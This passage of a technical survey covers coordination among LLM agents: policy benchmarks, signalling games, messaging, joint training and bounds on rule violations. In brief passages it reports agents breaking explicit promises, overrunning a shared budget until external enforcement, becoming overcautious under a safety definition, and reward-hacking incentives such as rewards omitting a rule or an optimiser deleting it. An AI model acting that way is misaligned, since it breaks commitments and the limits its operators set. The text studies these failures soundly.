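The best models can, however, be very consistent on tasks they are able to do. On the 467 tasks of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of dependent software calls, frontier models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between pass^1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. Even the weakest model completed 85.4% of the tasks at least once in five tries. The policies, as well as the models, therefore probably contribute to the larger gaps on policy benchmarks.

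Clearer rules help a great deal when the wording is the problem, as the jump from 1% to 90% shows. In the same experiment, showing Gemini 3 Pro examples of its past successes raised its score on the gap tasks only from 1% to 2%, because those successes contained no evidence that the policy was wrong. Choi and colleagues' system, which revises its notes on the policy after each task, reached 74% when a developer's feedback explained what the agent should have done. With only a pass or fail mark, it reached 31%, and its pass^4 was zero.

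Revised rules can introduce new errors. After one correction about travel insurance, the notes became too broad, and the agent allowed a cancellation that the insurance did not cover. A later correction fixed this. Overly precise rules can also cause failures. In *PolicyGuard*, a second model checked an agent's actions against a checklist version of the airline policy. In one task, the customer had already declined insurance, but the checker required the agent to formally offer it again. The agent completed this task in all four tries without the checker and in two of four with it.

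## If every agent has a sensible rule, will the team coordinate?

Suppose payment agents A and B both read the balance at step 0 and see $14,000. At step 1, each approves its own $3,000 invoice because it calculates that $11,000 would remain. Both follow the rule, whether it refers to the latest reading or to the true balance, because the account still holds $14,000 when they approve. But the bank pays both invoices, the balance falls to $8,000, and the team's reward is 2 − 100 = −98.

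The written rule restricts each agent's action separately, but the company's limit applies to both actions together. The feasible set contains the combinations of state and joint action that the hard constraints allow. With $14,000 in the account, it includes A paying alone and B paying alone, but not both paying. Separate permissions can't express this, because allowing A to pay and allowing B to pay also allows both to pay.

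Randomising doesn't solve this either. If two agents share a policy that ever approves a payment, both might pay, as in the earlier example with random approvals.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves more generally that whenever two or more agents share a budget, two of them can each make a payment that is valid from the same starting point, even though the two payments together exceed the budget. Collective constraints can also fail when agents share no resource. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes two equally creditworthy groups of loan applicants, one with thinner credit records and therefore less certain scores. Every component passes its own check on every decision because it treats applicants with the same cautious score alike, but the groups' approval rates can still differ by more than a collective limit allows.

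Different rules for the two agents can solve the payment problem. The account holds $4,000 more than the limit, so the company could let A spend up to $3,000 and B up to $1,000. If both comply, the balance stays above $10,000, but B can't pay its invoice even when A declines. A more flexible solution is for A to decide by step 1 and for B to read the balance at step 2 and decide at step 3. Under the original $10,000 rule, B then declines if it sees $11,000 and approves if it sees $14,000.

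Letting B go first would work equally well, so the order is a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if both agents follow it. Giving different roles to agents in identical positions is called symmetry breaking. A company that writes both prompts can choose an order. If two companies each wrote one prompt without consulting each other, both might choose "my agent goes first".

### Agents that have never worked together

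In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must work together without earlier contact or a chance to adapt. Their developers may agree beforehand on general principles, but not on conventions for the particular task. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs do this in small games modelled as Dec-POMDPs.

The study used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives a description of the game, its role and its history, and returns one action, so its local policy is implicit. A code agent receives only the description of the game and writes a program with one function for each role. The program is a complete joint policy that anyone can read.

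In self-play, a text agent plays with another instance of the same model, which has the same prompt but a different role. For a code agent, self-play means running the two halves of one program together. In cross-play, one agent takes the first role and a separately produced agent takes the second. Write πᵢ¹ for agent i's policy in role 1. The cross-play score of agents i and j is the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

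J(i, j) = ½ E[ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

Any convention, however arbitrary, can produce a high self-play score because both sides come from the same source, but a high cross-play score requires choices that a stranger would also make. Hayler and colleagues explained cross-play in the prompts and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score, so ignorance of the test cannot explain the failures.

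### Cat and Dog

Their main example is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can take a penalty to remove the wall, or signal without penalty using a light that Bob can see.

| Player | Action | Reward for the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Bail, which ends the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall | −5 |
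| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Bail | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the team earns −5 + 10 = 5. If she uses the light instead, and Bob reads it correctly with probability p, the expected return is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Alice should therefore signal only if she expects more than three-quarters of possible partners to share her convention. The threshold is higher if Bob sometimes bails. If he bails 20% of the time, he has to be right in about 81% of his guesses.

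The players can use either of two conventions, "on means cat" or "on means dog". They earn 10 if they use the same one and −10 if they use opposite ones. A stranger has no reason to prefer either, so the probability p that the players share a convention is 0.5, and signalling earns 0 on average. The best choice with a stranger is to remove the wall. If Bob sees only a light, he should guess if p is above 0.525 and otherwise bail.

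### What the agents did

Hayler and colleagues estimated each text agent's local policy by prompting it 100 times from the same point in the game. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. As Bob, Qwen3-Max guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. A team of two Qwen3-Max agents would therefore almost always guess "cat" and earn about 0 on average.

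A likely reason is that a text agent chooses each action in a separate call. When it sees a cat, it can argue that a light naturally means "cat", and when it sees a dog, that a light means "dog". Each argument is plausible alone, but a signal carries information only if the policy takes different actions at the two histories.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time and otherwise mostly turned on the light. In self-play it averaged 4.5 points, compared with −0.75 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which failed in 53% of games. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the choices that work best with a stranger: as Alice they removed the wall more than 95% of the time, and as Bob they bailed when they saw only a signal. Their choices were much worse with reasoning switched off.

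Gemini 3 Pro always used "on means cat", so it coordinated well with itself. In one game, it played Alice with GPT-5.2 as Bob. Gemini noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was safe, but signaled anyway. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural convention was "on means dog", did not consider bailing, and guessed wrong.

These failures could come from poor reasoning about the partner or from failing to detect that the players have no shared convention, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. The models also seemed strongly biased against giving up 5 points to remove the wall, even when they had identified it as the safe option.

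### New names, another language and a copy of oneself

Changing the words in a game's description doesn't change its payoffs, so an agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would behave the same way. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" and, separately, translated the whole description into German.

GPT models removed the wall more often with the coloured lights. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice, especially in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini still sent uninformative signals. Rewording the same decision problem can therefore change a model's local policy, which matters if two agents read the same website in different languages.

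In another test, coordination got worse when the prompt told each agent that its partner was an identical instance of itself. This information should help a model that has a stable idea of which convention is natural, since it could use that convention and earn 10. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from 75%, and turned the light on regardless of the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog. As Bob, they guessed more and bailed less.

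Signalling to a copy is sensible if the copy will read the signal correctly more than 75% of the time. The agents acted as if this condition held, but they had no consistent convention. Using the same model for Alice and Bob doesn't guarantee matching conventions, because their different roles and information mean that the two instances are answering different prompts.

### Do stronger models or more reasoning help?

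Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The table shows how often three frontier models removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model may write.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
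| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot but GPT-5.6 Sol only a little. Hayler and colleagues report that it lowered the returns of two smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average return fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often made up a shared convention and relied on its partner to follow it. The researchers describe a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1 and show no clear trend.

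### Conventions in code

Code agents show the gap between self-play and cross-play most clearly. The table gives their average returns in Cat and Dog. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model.

| Model | One program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
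| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Nearly every program worked when paired with itself, but none of the models' programs did well with those from other models. Many programs relied on ordering. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant "cat". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

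Shared habits of this kind can also help. In a card game called Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before choosing. Both players can choose B for a safe 8 points, or the first can use A and C to signal its card, which allows 10. Hayler and colleagues made a version in which two opposite codes work equally well. Code agents from different models mostly agreed on A for card 1 and C for card 2, and averaged 9.5 points. Older coordination algorithms, which can't use the action names, score the safe 8. In the original version, only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, earns 10 every time. Some agents worked this out while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.5.

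Symmetry breaking fails in a similar way. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap ends of a passage whose middle fits only one. Claude Opus 4.5's programs finished in five steps when paired with copies of themselves, but two of the three pairs of separately written Claude programs failed. Across models, some programs gave priority to the agent heading left and others to the one heading right, so both agents could wait or both could try to enter.

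Text agents did better where the task's wording pointed to an answer that people would also find obvious. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its hand to indicate which of its partner's cards is the target. When an exact match, a shared feature or simple elimination was enough, text agents from four developers always chose the hint a person would choose. They roughly matched human scores overall. Code agents did poorly because they relied on sorted lists and numbered positions rather than obvious similarities.

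### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers who can't agree on conventions for an unknown task might still agree on how their agents should treat conventions in general. Hayler and colleagues add the same short text describing this general approach to every agent's prompt, and call it a coordination-friendly definition.

Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent has to check whether it could replace its signal with an equivalent one, and whether it is relying on roles that two symmetric players could swap. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the test because "on means dog" would work equally well. Removing the wall passes because Bob can then see the animal and needs no convention to recognise it.

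This worked very well in Cat and Dog. In a cross-play test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing scored exactly 5. Without the definition, the averages ranged from −1 to 7, with only five games per pairing. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were much less effective than the definition. Code agents from different models also improved, scoring between 3.9 and 4.7 points. If only Alice has the definition, the team should still earn 5, because any competent partner can name an animal in plain view. If only Bob has it, he will bail whenever Alice signals, and the team will earn 0.5.

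The table shows self-play results for text agents in four games. A game counts as a failure if its return is at or below the threshold Hayler and colleagues set for it.

| Game | Model | Return without | Return with | Failures without | Failures with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi (original) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
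| Tiny Hanabi (original) | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |

Across nine games, the definition reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The average return rose in only three of those six games for Grok and two of those five for GPT-5.2, so the definition was less useful than the drop in failures suggests. A team that always takes the safe option rarely fails but may earn much less.

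For code agents, the hand-written definition brought clear gains only in Cat and Dog and in a game where agents choose between a lever marked with a big red arrow and one with a slightly higher reward. It lowered the average across models from 9.5 to 7.1 in the version of Tiny Hanabi where alphabetical order had worked. That convention was arbitrary, but most of the agents happened to share it.

### When agents become too cautious

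Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog that lets the players form a convention as they play. Bob can bail in the first round, learn the right answer, and so work out what Alice's signal meant. If Alice keeps to the same code, he can earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that does this for a harder variant of the game.

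After the first round, both players' histories contain evidence for the convention, so it is no longer arbitrary in the relevant sense. But agents with the hand-written definition still avoided signalling, paying for the safe option in all ten rounds and earning 50.

The definition also made the agents too cautious in Brittle Bridge, where two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Each agent sometimes waited for the other to go first. Grok's failure rate doubled, although its average return improved, because long waits replaced collapses, each of which carried a 1,000-point penalty. A ban on roles that could be swapped removes the risk of collapse, but it also rules out the solution, because one agent has to go first.

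Hayler and colleagues would rather an agent be too cautious than rely on conventions its partner may not share. That is reasonable when a mismatch would do serious harm, as with the payment limit, but less so in repeated tasks where early mistakes do little harm. An agent that sees enough of its partner's behaviour can also adapt to it. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (2026), Jing, Li and colleagues had an LLM predict an unfamiliar partner's next moves from earlier ones, then simulated possible continuations before each action. This generally beat other methods in the cooking game Overcooked.

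Hayler and colleagues also searched automatically for a better definition. One model proposed edits, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and for Brittle Bridge, and a critic revised them to fit each proposed definition. The search kept definitions that raised cross-play scores. The winning definition is about a third as long as the hand-written text. It begins "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" and also includes an instruction to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason.

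This wording instructs agents to consider how an action would work with different partners, without banning all arbitrary conventions. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's self-play as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, even though the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved cross-play between programs written by different models, but not between programs written by the same model. Neither wording raised text agents' scores in a small version of the card game Hanabi, where most failures occurred because agents made different assumptions about what a hint implies.

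### How far do messages help?

The agents in these games could not talk, but real teams often can. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) varied the number of messages in a classic problem about shared resources. Five philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

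All the agents acted at the same time with the same standard prompt. Without messages, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose legal actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of games, since random choices break the symmetry. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let the Gemini agents broadcast messages before each action.

| Rounds of messages | Games | Deadlocks | 95% confidence interval |
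| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| 1 | 30 | 86.7% | 70–95% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.0% | 0–16% |
| 5 | 20 | 5.0% | 1–24% |

One round of messages made almost no difference. All five agents send their first message before reading the others', so they can announce the same plan and discover the conflict only when they act. With more rounds, they can respond to one another and settle on different roles. The experiment covers one older model and few games, but the difference between one round and three is too large to be chance.

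A written convention worked equally well without any messages. An extra paragraph in the prompt set the rule that even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This reduced deadlocks to zero in 20 games and avoided three rounds of messages, which required four to five times as many model calls. However, the prompts must have a common author, or their authors must agree on the convention.

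Messages about intentions also help only to the extent that agents do what they announce. In the games with three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time. That was enough to prevent deadlock, which requires an unlucky combination of choices by all five. The payment agents need to be much more reliable. Suppose B promises not to pay and keeps its promise with probability r. If A approves its own invoice, the expected reward is r − 98(1 − r). If A declines, it is 1 − r. Approving is better only if r is above 0.99.

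Results on more realistic tasks are less encouraging. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software and let them exchange messages freely. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Messaging reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents sometimes broke explicit promises.

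*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for useful communication: the format must preserve the necessary information, the sender must select the relevant part, and the recipient must use it correctly. Even perfect communication cannot supply information that no agent has. Heng tested GPT-6 Sol on revision logs with the decisive last event hidden, leaving three equally possible answers. The model solved 14 of 40 tasks alone and 13 of 40 with a second agent checking its work. It solved all 40 when given the missing fact in one sentence.

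Information about a shared limit may not be enough either. Heng gave teams of three agents a joint limit of 20 command runs. All five teams exceeded it, using 57 to 72 runs. When the agents could see the live total, the median fell from 70 runs to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. The overruns stopped only when software outside the agents enforced the limit.

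## What does joint training add to a prompt?

Agents with sensible rules can fail as a team because they lack a shared convention, which joint training can supply. Developers run the agents together on practice tasks, score the team's result, and adjust the models to make successful behaviour more likely. This can greatly improve a team's results, but it only encourages what the developers score, which may not include following the written rule.

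### Changing the text and changing the weights

A model's weights θ are the numbers that determine how it scores each possible next token. The induced policy is π(a | h; p, θ), so a developer can change it by changing the prompt p or the weights.

Editing a prompt takes little compute, works on models whose weights the developer can't access, and leaves a text that people can read. Joint training stores its changes in weights that people can't read, but it can change behaviour a great deal. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), it raised accuracy on planning tasks from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%.

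Neither kind of change guarantees that the model will follow the written rule. The $10,000 rule is only an input to the model, both before and after training. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so training can make a forbidden approval very unlikely but not impossible. Some software discards the least likely tokens, but it chooses them by their probability, not by whether a rule forbids them.

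### Training on a shared reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error, using rewards. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM teams with a method called MAGRPO. All agents share one reward, so nobody has to design a separate reward for each role.

At each turn, every agent writes a group of G responses. The software combines them into G joint actions and records the return R that follows each one. The advantage of joint action g is its return minus the group's average:

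A(g) = R(g) − (1/G) Σₖ R(k)

Training makes each agent's response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each agent still chooses its response using only its own history, so the agents can run separately after training.

The payment agents show how this can produce a convention. Suppose both have read $14,000 and must decide at the same moment, and they approve with probabilities q_A and q_B. With the rewards used earlier, the expected return is

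J = q_A + q_B − 100 q_A q_B

Raising q_A changes J at a rate of 1 − 100 q_B. Training therefore makes A approve more often if B approves less than 1% of the time, and less often if B approves more than that. If both start at 50%, both begin to approve less often. If one happens to fall below 1% first, the other starts to approve more often. The team can end up with one agent that always approves and one that never does, which earns the maximum of 1 point. This requires the agents to have separate weights or contexts that tell them apart.

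Liu and colleagues had two small coding models write a program together without communicating, with one writing a helper function and the other writing the main function. On problems suited to this division, the untrained pair passed 40.1% of tests, or 55.2% if the second model could read the first one's code. After joint training, the pair passed 71.2%, or 75.0% when the models also got a second turn with error reports. A single model of about the same total size passed 66.7% after its own training. The model trained to write the main function often added backup code in case the helper function was wrong, although the prompt did not ask for this.

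### A critic that sees every history

MAGRPO requires many model calls in longer tasks, because each response leads to a new situation that needs its own group of responses. With two agents, four turns and groups of four, an episode takes 680 model calls, compared with eight if each agent generated a single response per turn.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, replace the group average with a critic, a model that learns to predict the team's return. They use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic V sees the joint history h, which contains every agent's local history. After each turn, it gives an estimate of how much better things went than expected:

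δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Here r is the turn's reward and h′ is the next joint history. Training uses δ to adjust all the agents' policies, which are called actors. Each actor sees only its own history, and the developers remove the critic once training ends. Training with the critic can therefore help agent A learn that B usually pays at step 1, but A can't use the critic to find out whether B has paid today.

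The shared critic helped most in long tasks. Two agents had to build block letters in Minecraft and were scored on how well the result overlapped with the target. They scored 5.9% with prompts alone, 50.6% with MAGRPO and 68.5% with the shared critic. When each agent had its own critic, which received only that agent's history, they scored 44.6%, because the partner's policy kept changing in ways the critic could not observe. In a short summarising task, all three training methods scored between 93% and 96%. In coding, MAGRPO did about as well as the shared critic but needed roughly 5,000 training steps instead of 2,000.

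Joint training does not always improve a team's performance. According to *TeamTR* (2026), existing methods for fine-tuning teams cannot guarantee steady improvement.

### Learning beliefs about the task and the partner

An actor with a long history has to work out from raw text what its partner knows and what remains to be done. Chen and colleagues added a small network called a belief encoder to help with this. At each turn, the encoder f takes structured facts x that the agent has access to, such as its position and the messages it has received. It combines them with its own memory z:

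(c, z′) = f(x, z)

The output c is a list of numbers that represents the agent's belief, and z′ is the memory for the next turn. The actor becomes π(a | h, c), and the critic uses all the agents' beliefs to predict the return.

During training, the encoder also has to predict two things, called auxiliary targets. The first is hidden facts about the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge. The second is the type of action the partner takes, such as placing a block or sending a message. The correct answers come from the environment's internal records, which the agents never see. These predictions give the encoder something to learn from at every turn, even if the main reward comes only at the end. At run time, each agent keeps only its actor and encoder.

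The beliefs lose no information relevant to value if they predict the return G as well as everything the agents know, written F:

E[G | F, c] = E[G | c]

The value computed from the beliefs then equals the value computed from F. This condition is an assumption, and the proof doesn't show that training will satisfy it. If the beliefs don't satisfy it, the critic's estimates get worse, but each actor can still use its own history.

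The table shows success rates for the Minecraft and tool tasks and answer-matching scores for the search tasks, all in percent. Every agent started as the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Two agents, prompts only | One trained agent | Two agents, shared critic | Two agents, critic and beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minecraft: gather resources | 0.0 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Minecraft: build a bridge | 0.0 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
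| Search in two languages | 37.3 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Search text and tables | 16.9 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operate a simulated phone | 33.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Manage files | 25.3 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

Beliefs helped most on the phone task, where one agent could only look things up and the other could only make changes. The second agent needed facts such as contact numbers from the first, so it helped to keep track of which ones were still missing. Each auxiliary target was useful alone. Predicting the partner's actions helped more on the bridge task, while predicting hidden facts helped more on the other five.

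A single trained agent beat the pair without beliefs on two tasks. The full method beat the single agent in the two-language search, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The test sets were also small, with 3 to 30 tasks each.

### Optimising the prompt instead

Software can also search for a better prompt without changing the model's weights. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent in a small grid world. One model call describes the scene and a second chooses the action, each with its own prompt. After a batch of games, another LLM looks for the causes of failures and decides which prompt is responsible, and a further call rewrites that prompt. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on practice games and then on a separate, fixed set of 20 games.

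In the hardest task, where the agent has to put one object next to another, optimisation raised the success rate from 8.3% to 72.5%. This result depended on the settings. Two runs with a stricter first test ended at 6.7% and 10.8%. When the software accepted every edit, it still found good prompts but did not keep them.

The improvements did not always carry over to other tasks. One prompt optimised for the hardest task raised success at opening doors from 54% to 65%, but success at picking up objects fell from 96% to 91%. No prompt optimised for another task got above 15% on the hardest one.

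If the optimiser can edit the written rule, it can weaken or delete the rule whenever that raises the score. A company can prevent this by keeping the rule in a section the optimiser can't change. Even then, new text around the rule may affect how often the agent follows it.

### A guarantee for learning to hand off work

Most of these methods have no guarantee of how close their result is to the best possible. *Learning to Hand Off* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a narrower problem, in which agents work one at a time and pass along a shared item, such as a draft solution. The theorem covers the case where each agent's model and prompt stay fixed and the agents learn only whom to pass the work to.

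Each agent i estimates Qᵢ(o, j), the return it can expect if it sees o and hands over to agent j. Agent j then reports b, its own highest estimate for the next hand-off. Agent i moves its estimate towards

y = R + γ^τ b

where R is the reward collected between the two hand-offs and τ is the number of steps between them. The agents do not have to reveal their prompts, reasoning or histories to one another.

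Li and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice maths questions with four GPT-4o-mini agents. When choosing where to send the work, an agent saw only whether an answer had been given, changed, checked and judged correct. The learned hand-offs matched the best of several hand-designed workflows on three datasets, with accuracies of 83.6%, 88.1% and 96.0%. On the easiest questions, the agents learned to skip the checker, which was introducing errors.

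The theorem limits the average squared difference between the estimates after T updates and the true optimal values:

error ≤ 2α² + network error + C(1 + t)(1 + log(T + 1))/T

In the last term, C is a constant and t measures how quickly the process forgets its starting point. This term shrinks towards zero with more training. The network error remains if the neural network can't represent the right values. The first term comes from each agent's limited view:

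α = (ε + γ̄Lδ)/(1 − γ̄)

As with approximate information states, ε measures how badly that view predicts the reward, and δ measures how badly it predicts what happens next. L measures how sensitive the values are to δ, and γ̄ is the largest average discount over one hand-off. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and γ̄ = 0.9, α is 1, so the limit stays at or above 2 however long the agents train.

The proof assumes that rewards and the time between hand-offs are bounded, and that the agents keep trying every option in every situation. It also assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear function near its starting point and that errors shrink from one hand-off to the next. The process must stay the same, so the guarantee would no longer hold if one of the models were updated. It also does not cover agents that learn their actions as well as their hand-offs.

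This guarantee covers return but not whether an agent obeys a rule. The theorem treats what each LLM does with the work as a fixed part of the environment. If payment agent A approves a forbidden invoice 4.5% of the time, the other agents may learn to send their invoices elsewhere, but A will still approve a forbidden invoice 4.5% of the time. The error is also an average of squared errors, weighted by how often each situation occurs. An estimate that is off by 10 points in a situation that occurs once in a thousand times adds only 10² × 0.001 = 0.1 to that average, even if the rule was written for that situation.

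### New partners and changed tools

The trained teams described above worked with their training partners, so their scores are closer to self-play than to cross-play. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that joint training assumes a fixed team, although agents on a network often belong to different owners. If A has learned to pay every invoice because B never does, replacing B with another company's agent that also pays invoices could take the account below its limit.

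Training with more varied partners can help. In *NestRL* (2026), two conventional reinforcement-learning agents succeeded in 53% and 35% of games with partners that adapted to them. When their training included adaptive partners, they succeeded in 87% and 92%. An LLM agent without such training succeeded in 89%, so general knowledge can sometimes replace such training. But when the partners also differed in what they could do, the LLM agent succeeded in only 33% of games, while an agent trained with the NestRL method succeeded in 77%.

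A change of tools causes a similar problem. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning carried over well to harder or easier versions of the same environment, but less well to new environments. They linked the weaker transfer to differences in background knowledge and in the form of the observations and actions.

### When the reward omits the rule

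Suppose the payment team's reward were just 1 point per invoice paid. The rule forbids Agent A from approving its invoice after reading a balance of $11,000, but Agent A would earn a point for doing so. Training would make that approval more likely even though the prompt still contained the rule.

Real rewards also leave out important things. In the summarising task, Liu and colleagues scored summaries on their lengths, their shared vocabulary and their use of transition words such as "however", so a false summary could earn the maximum score. They also left out the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, to encourage larger changes. Nothing in that objective therefore preserves the model's earlier tendency to follow instructions.

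In their search tasks, Chen and colleagues set the penalties for wrong or unsupported answers to zero and relied on rewards for good evidence and agreement. In the file task, completing the job earned 3.3 points, while an error in an irreversible operation, such as deleting a file, carried an extra penalty of 0.12. The environment blocked agents from moving or deleting a file unless they had learned its location in an earlier turn. The 73.0% success rate therefore can't show whether the agents would have followed that restriction if it had appeared only in their prompts.

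Adding the rule to the reward helps, but an agent can still gain by risking a violation if the expected penalty is small enough. With the payment team's original penalty of 100 points, approving is better for A than declining whenever the chance that B has already paid is below 1%. A perfectly trained agent would therefore approve at a risk of 0.5%, although a strict limit on the true balance allows no risk.

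## How do small failure rates add up, and what can tests and proofs show?

Prompts and training can make departures from a written rule rare, but they add up because a team makes many decisions. If five agents each have a 0.1% chance of departing from their rules at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 20 steps can be as high as 10%. Tests can put an upper limit on such a rate under the tested conditions. Proofs can give exact probabilities, but so far only for small problems with a complete mathematical model.

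### Adding up the departures

Suppose each of n agents makes one decision at each of H steps. Suppose also that an agent's departure rate is at most e at every history it can reach while the whole team is still following its rules. For a particular agent to be among the first to depart, at a particular step, everyone must have complied until then and the agent must depart at that step. The probability of this is at most e. There are nH combinations of agent and step, so

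Pr(any departure) ≤ nHe

With five agents, 20 steps and e = 0.001, the limit is 5 × 20 × 0.001 = 10%. If the departures are independent and each has probability 0.001, the exact figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

The limit holds whether or not the departures are independent. If all five agents always departed at the same moments, the chance of any departure would be only 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2.0%, but each departure would involve all five.

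Small changes in e have a large effect on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate how many steps the model can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing about 693.

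The rate may also change during a task, in which case nHe becomes a sum of the separate rates. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent whose error rate rises as its context fills up. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but some information is lost in the handover. They measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task and correctly predicted that using a new agent every five steps would beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. Success rates were within 9 percentage points of the prediction.

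### From departures to lost return

To turn this into a limit on lost return, compare the team with a compliant version of itself. Whenever an agent is about to depart, the compliant version instead draws an action from those the rule allows, in the proportions the agent would normally use. If both versions use the same random draws, their episodes are identical until the first departure. If no two episodes can differ in return by more than Δ, then

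J(compliant team) − J(actual team) ≤ nHe × Δ

The payment team has two agents and four steps, and its return lies between −98 and 1, so Δ is 99. With e = 0.001, the chance of a departure is at most 0.8%, and the expected loss is at most 0.008 × 99 = 0.79 points. The team can earn only 1 point, so even this low rate could remove most of the possible gain. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because most departures would not take the account below its limit.

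The bound compares the team only with its compliant version, which can itself earn −98, as the payment agents did.

A tighter limit is possible if the team earns between 0 and 1 point at every step. A departure at step t can then affect only the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is at most

ne × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = neH(H + 1)/2

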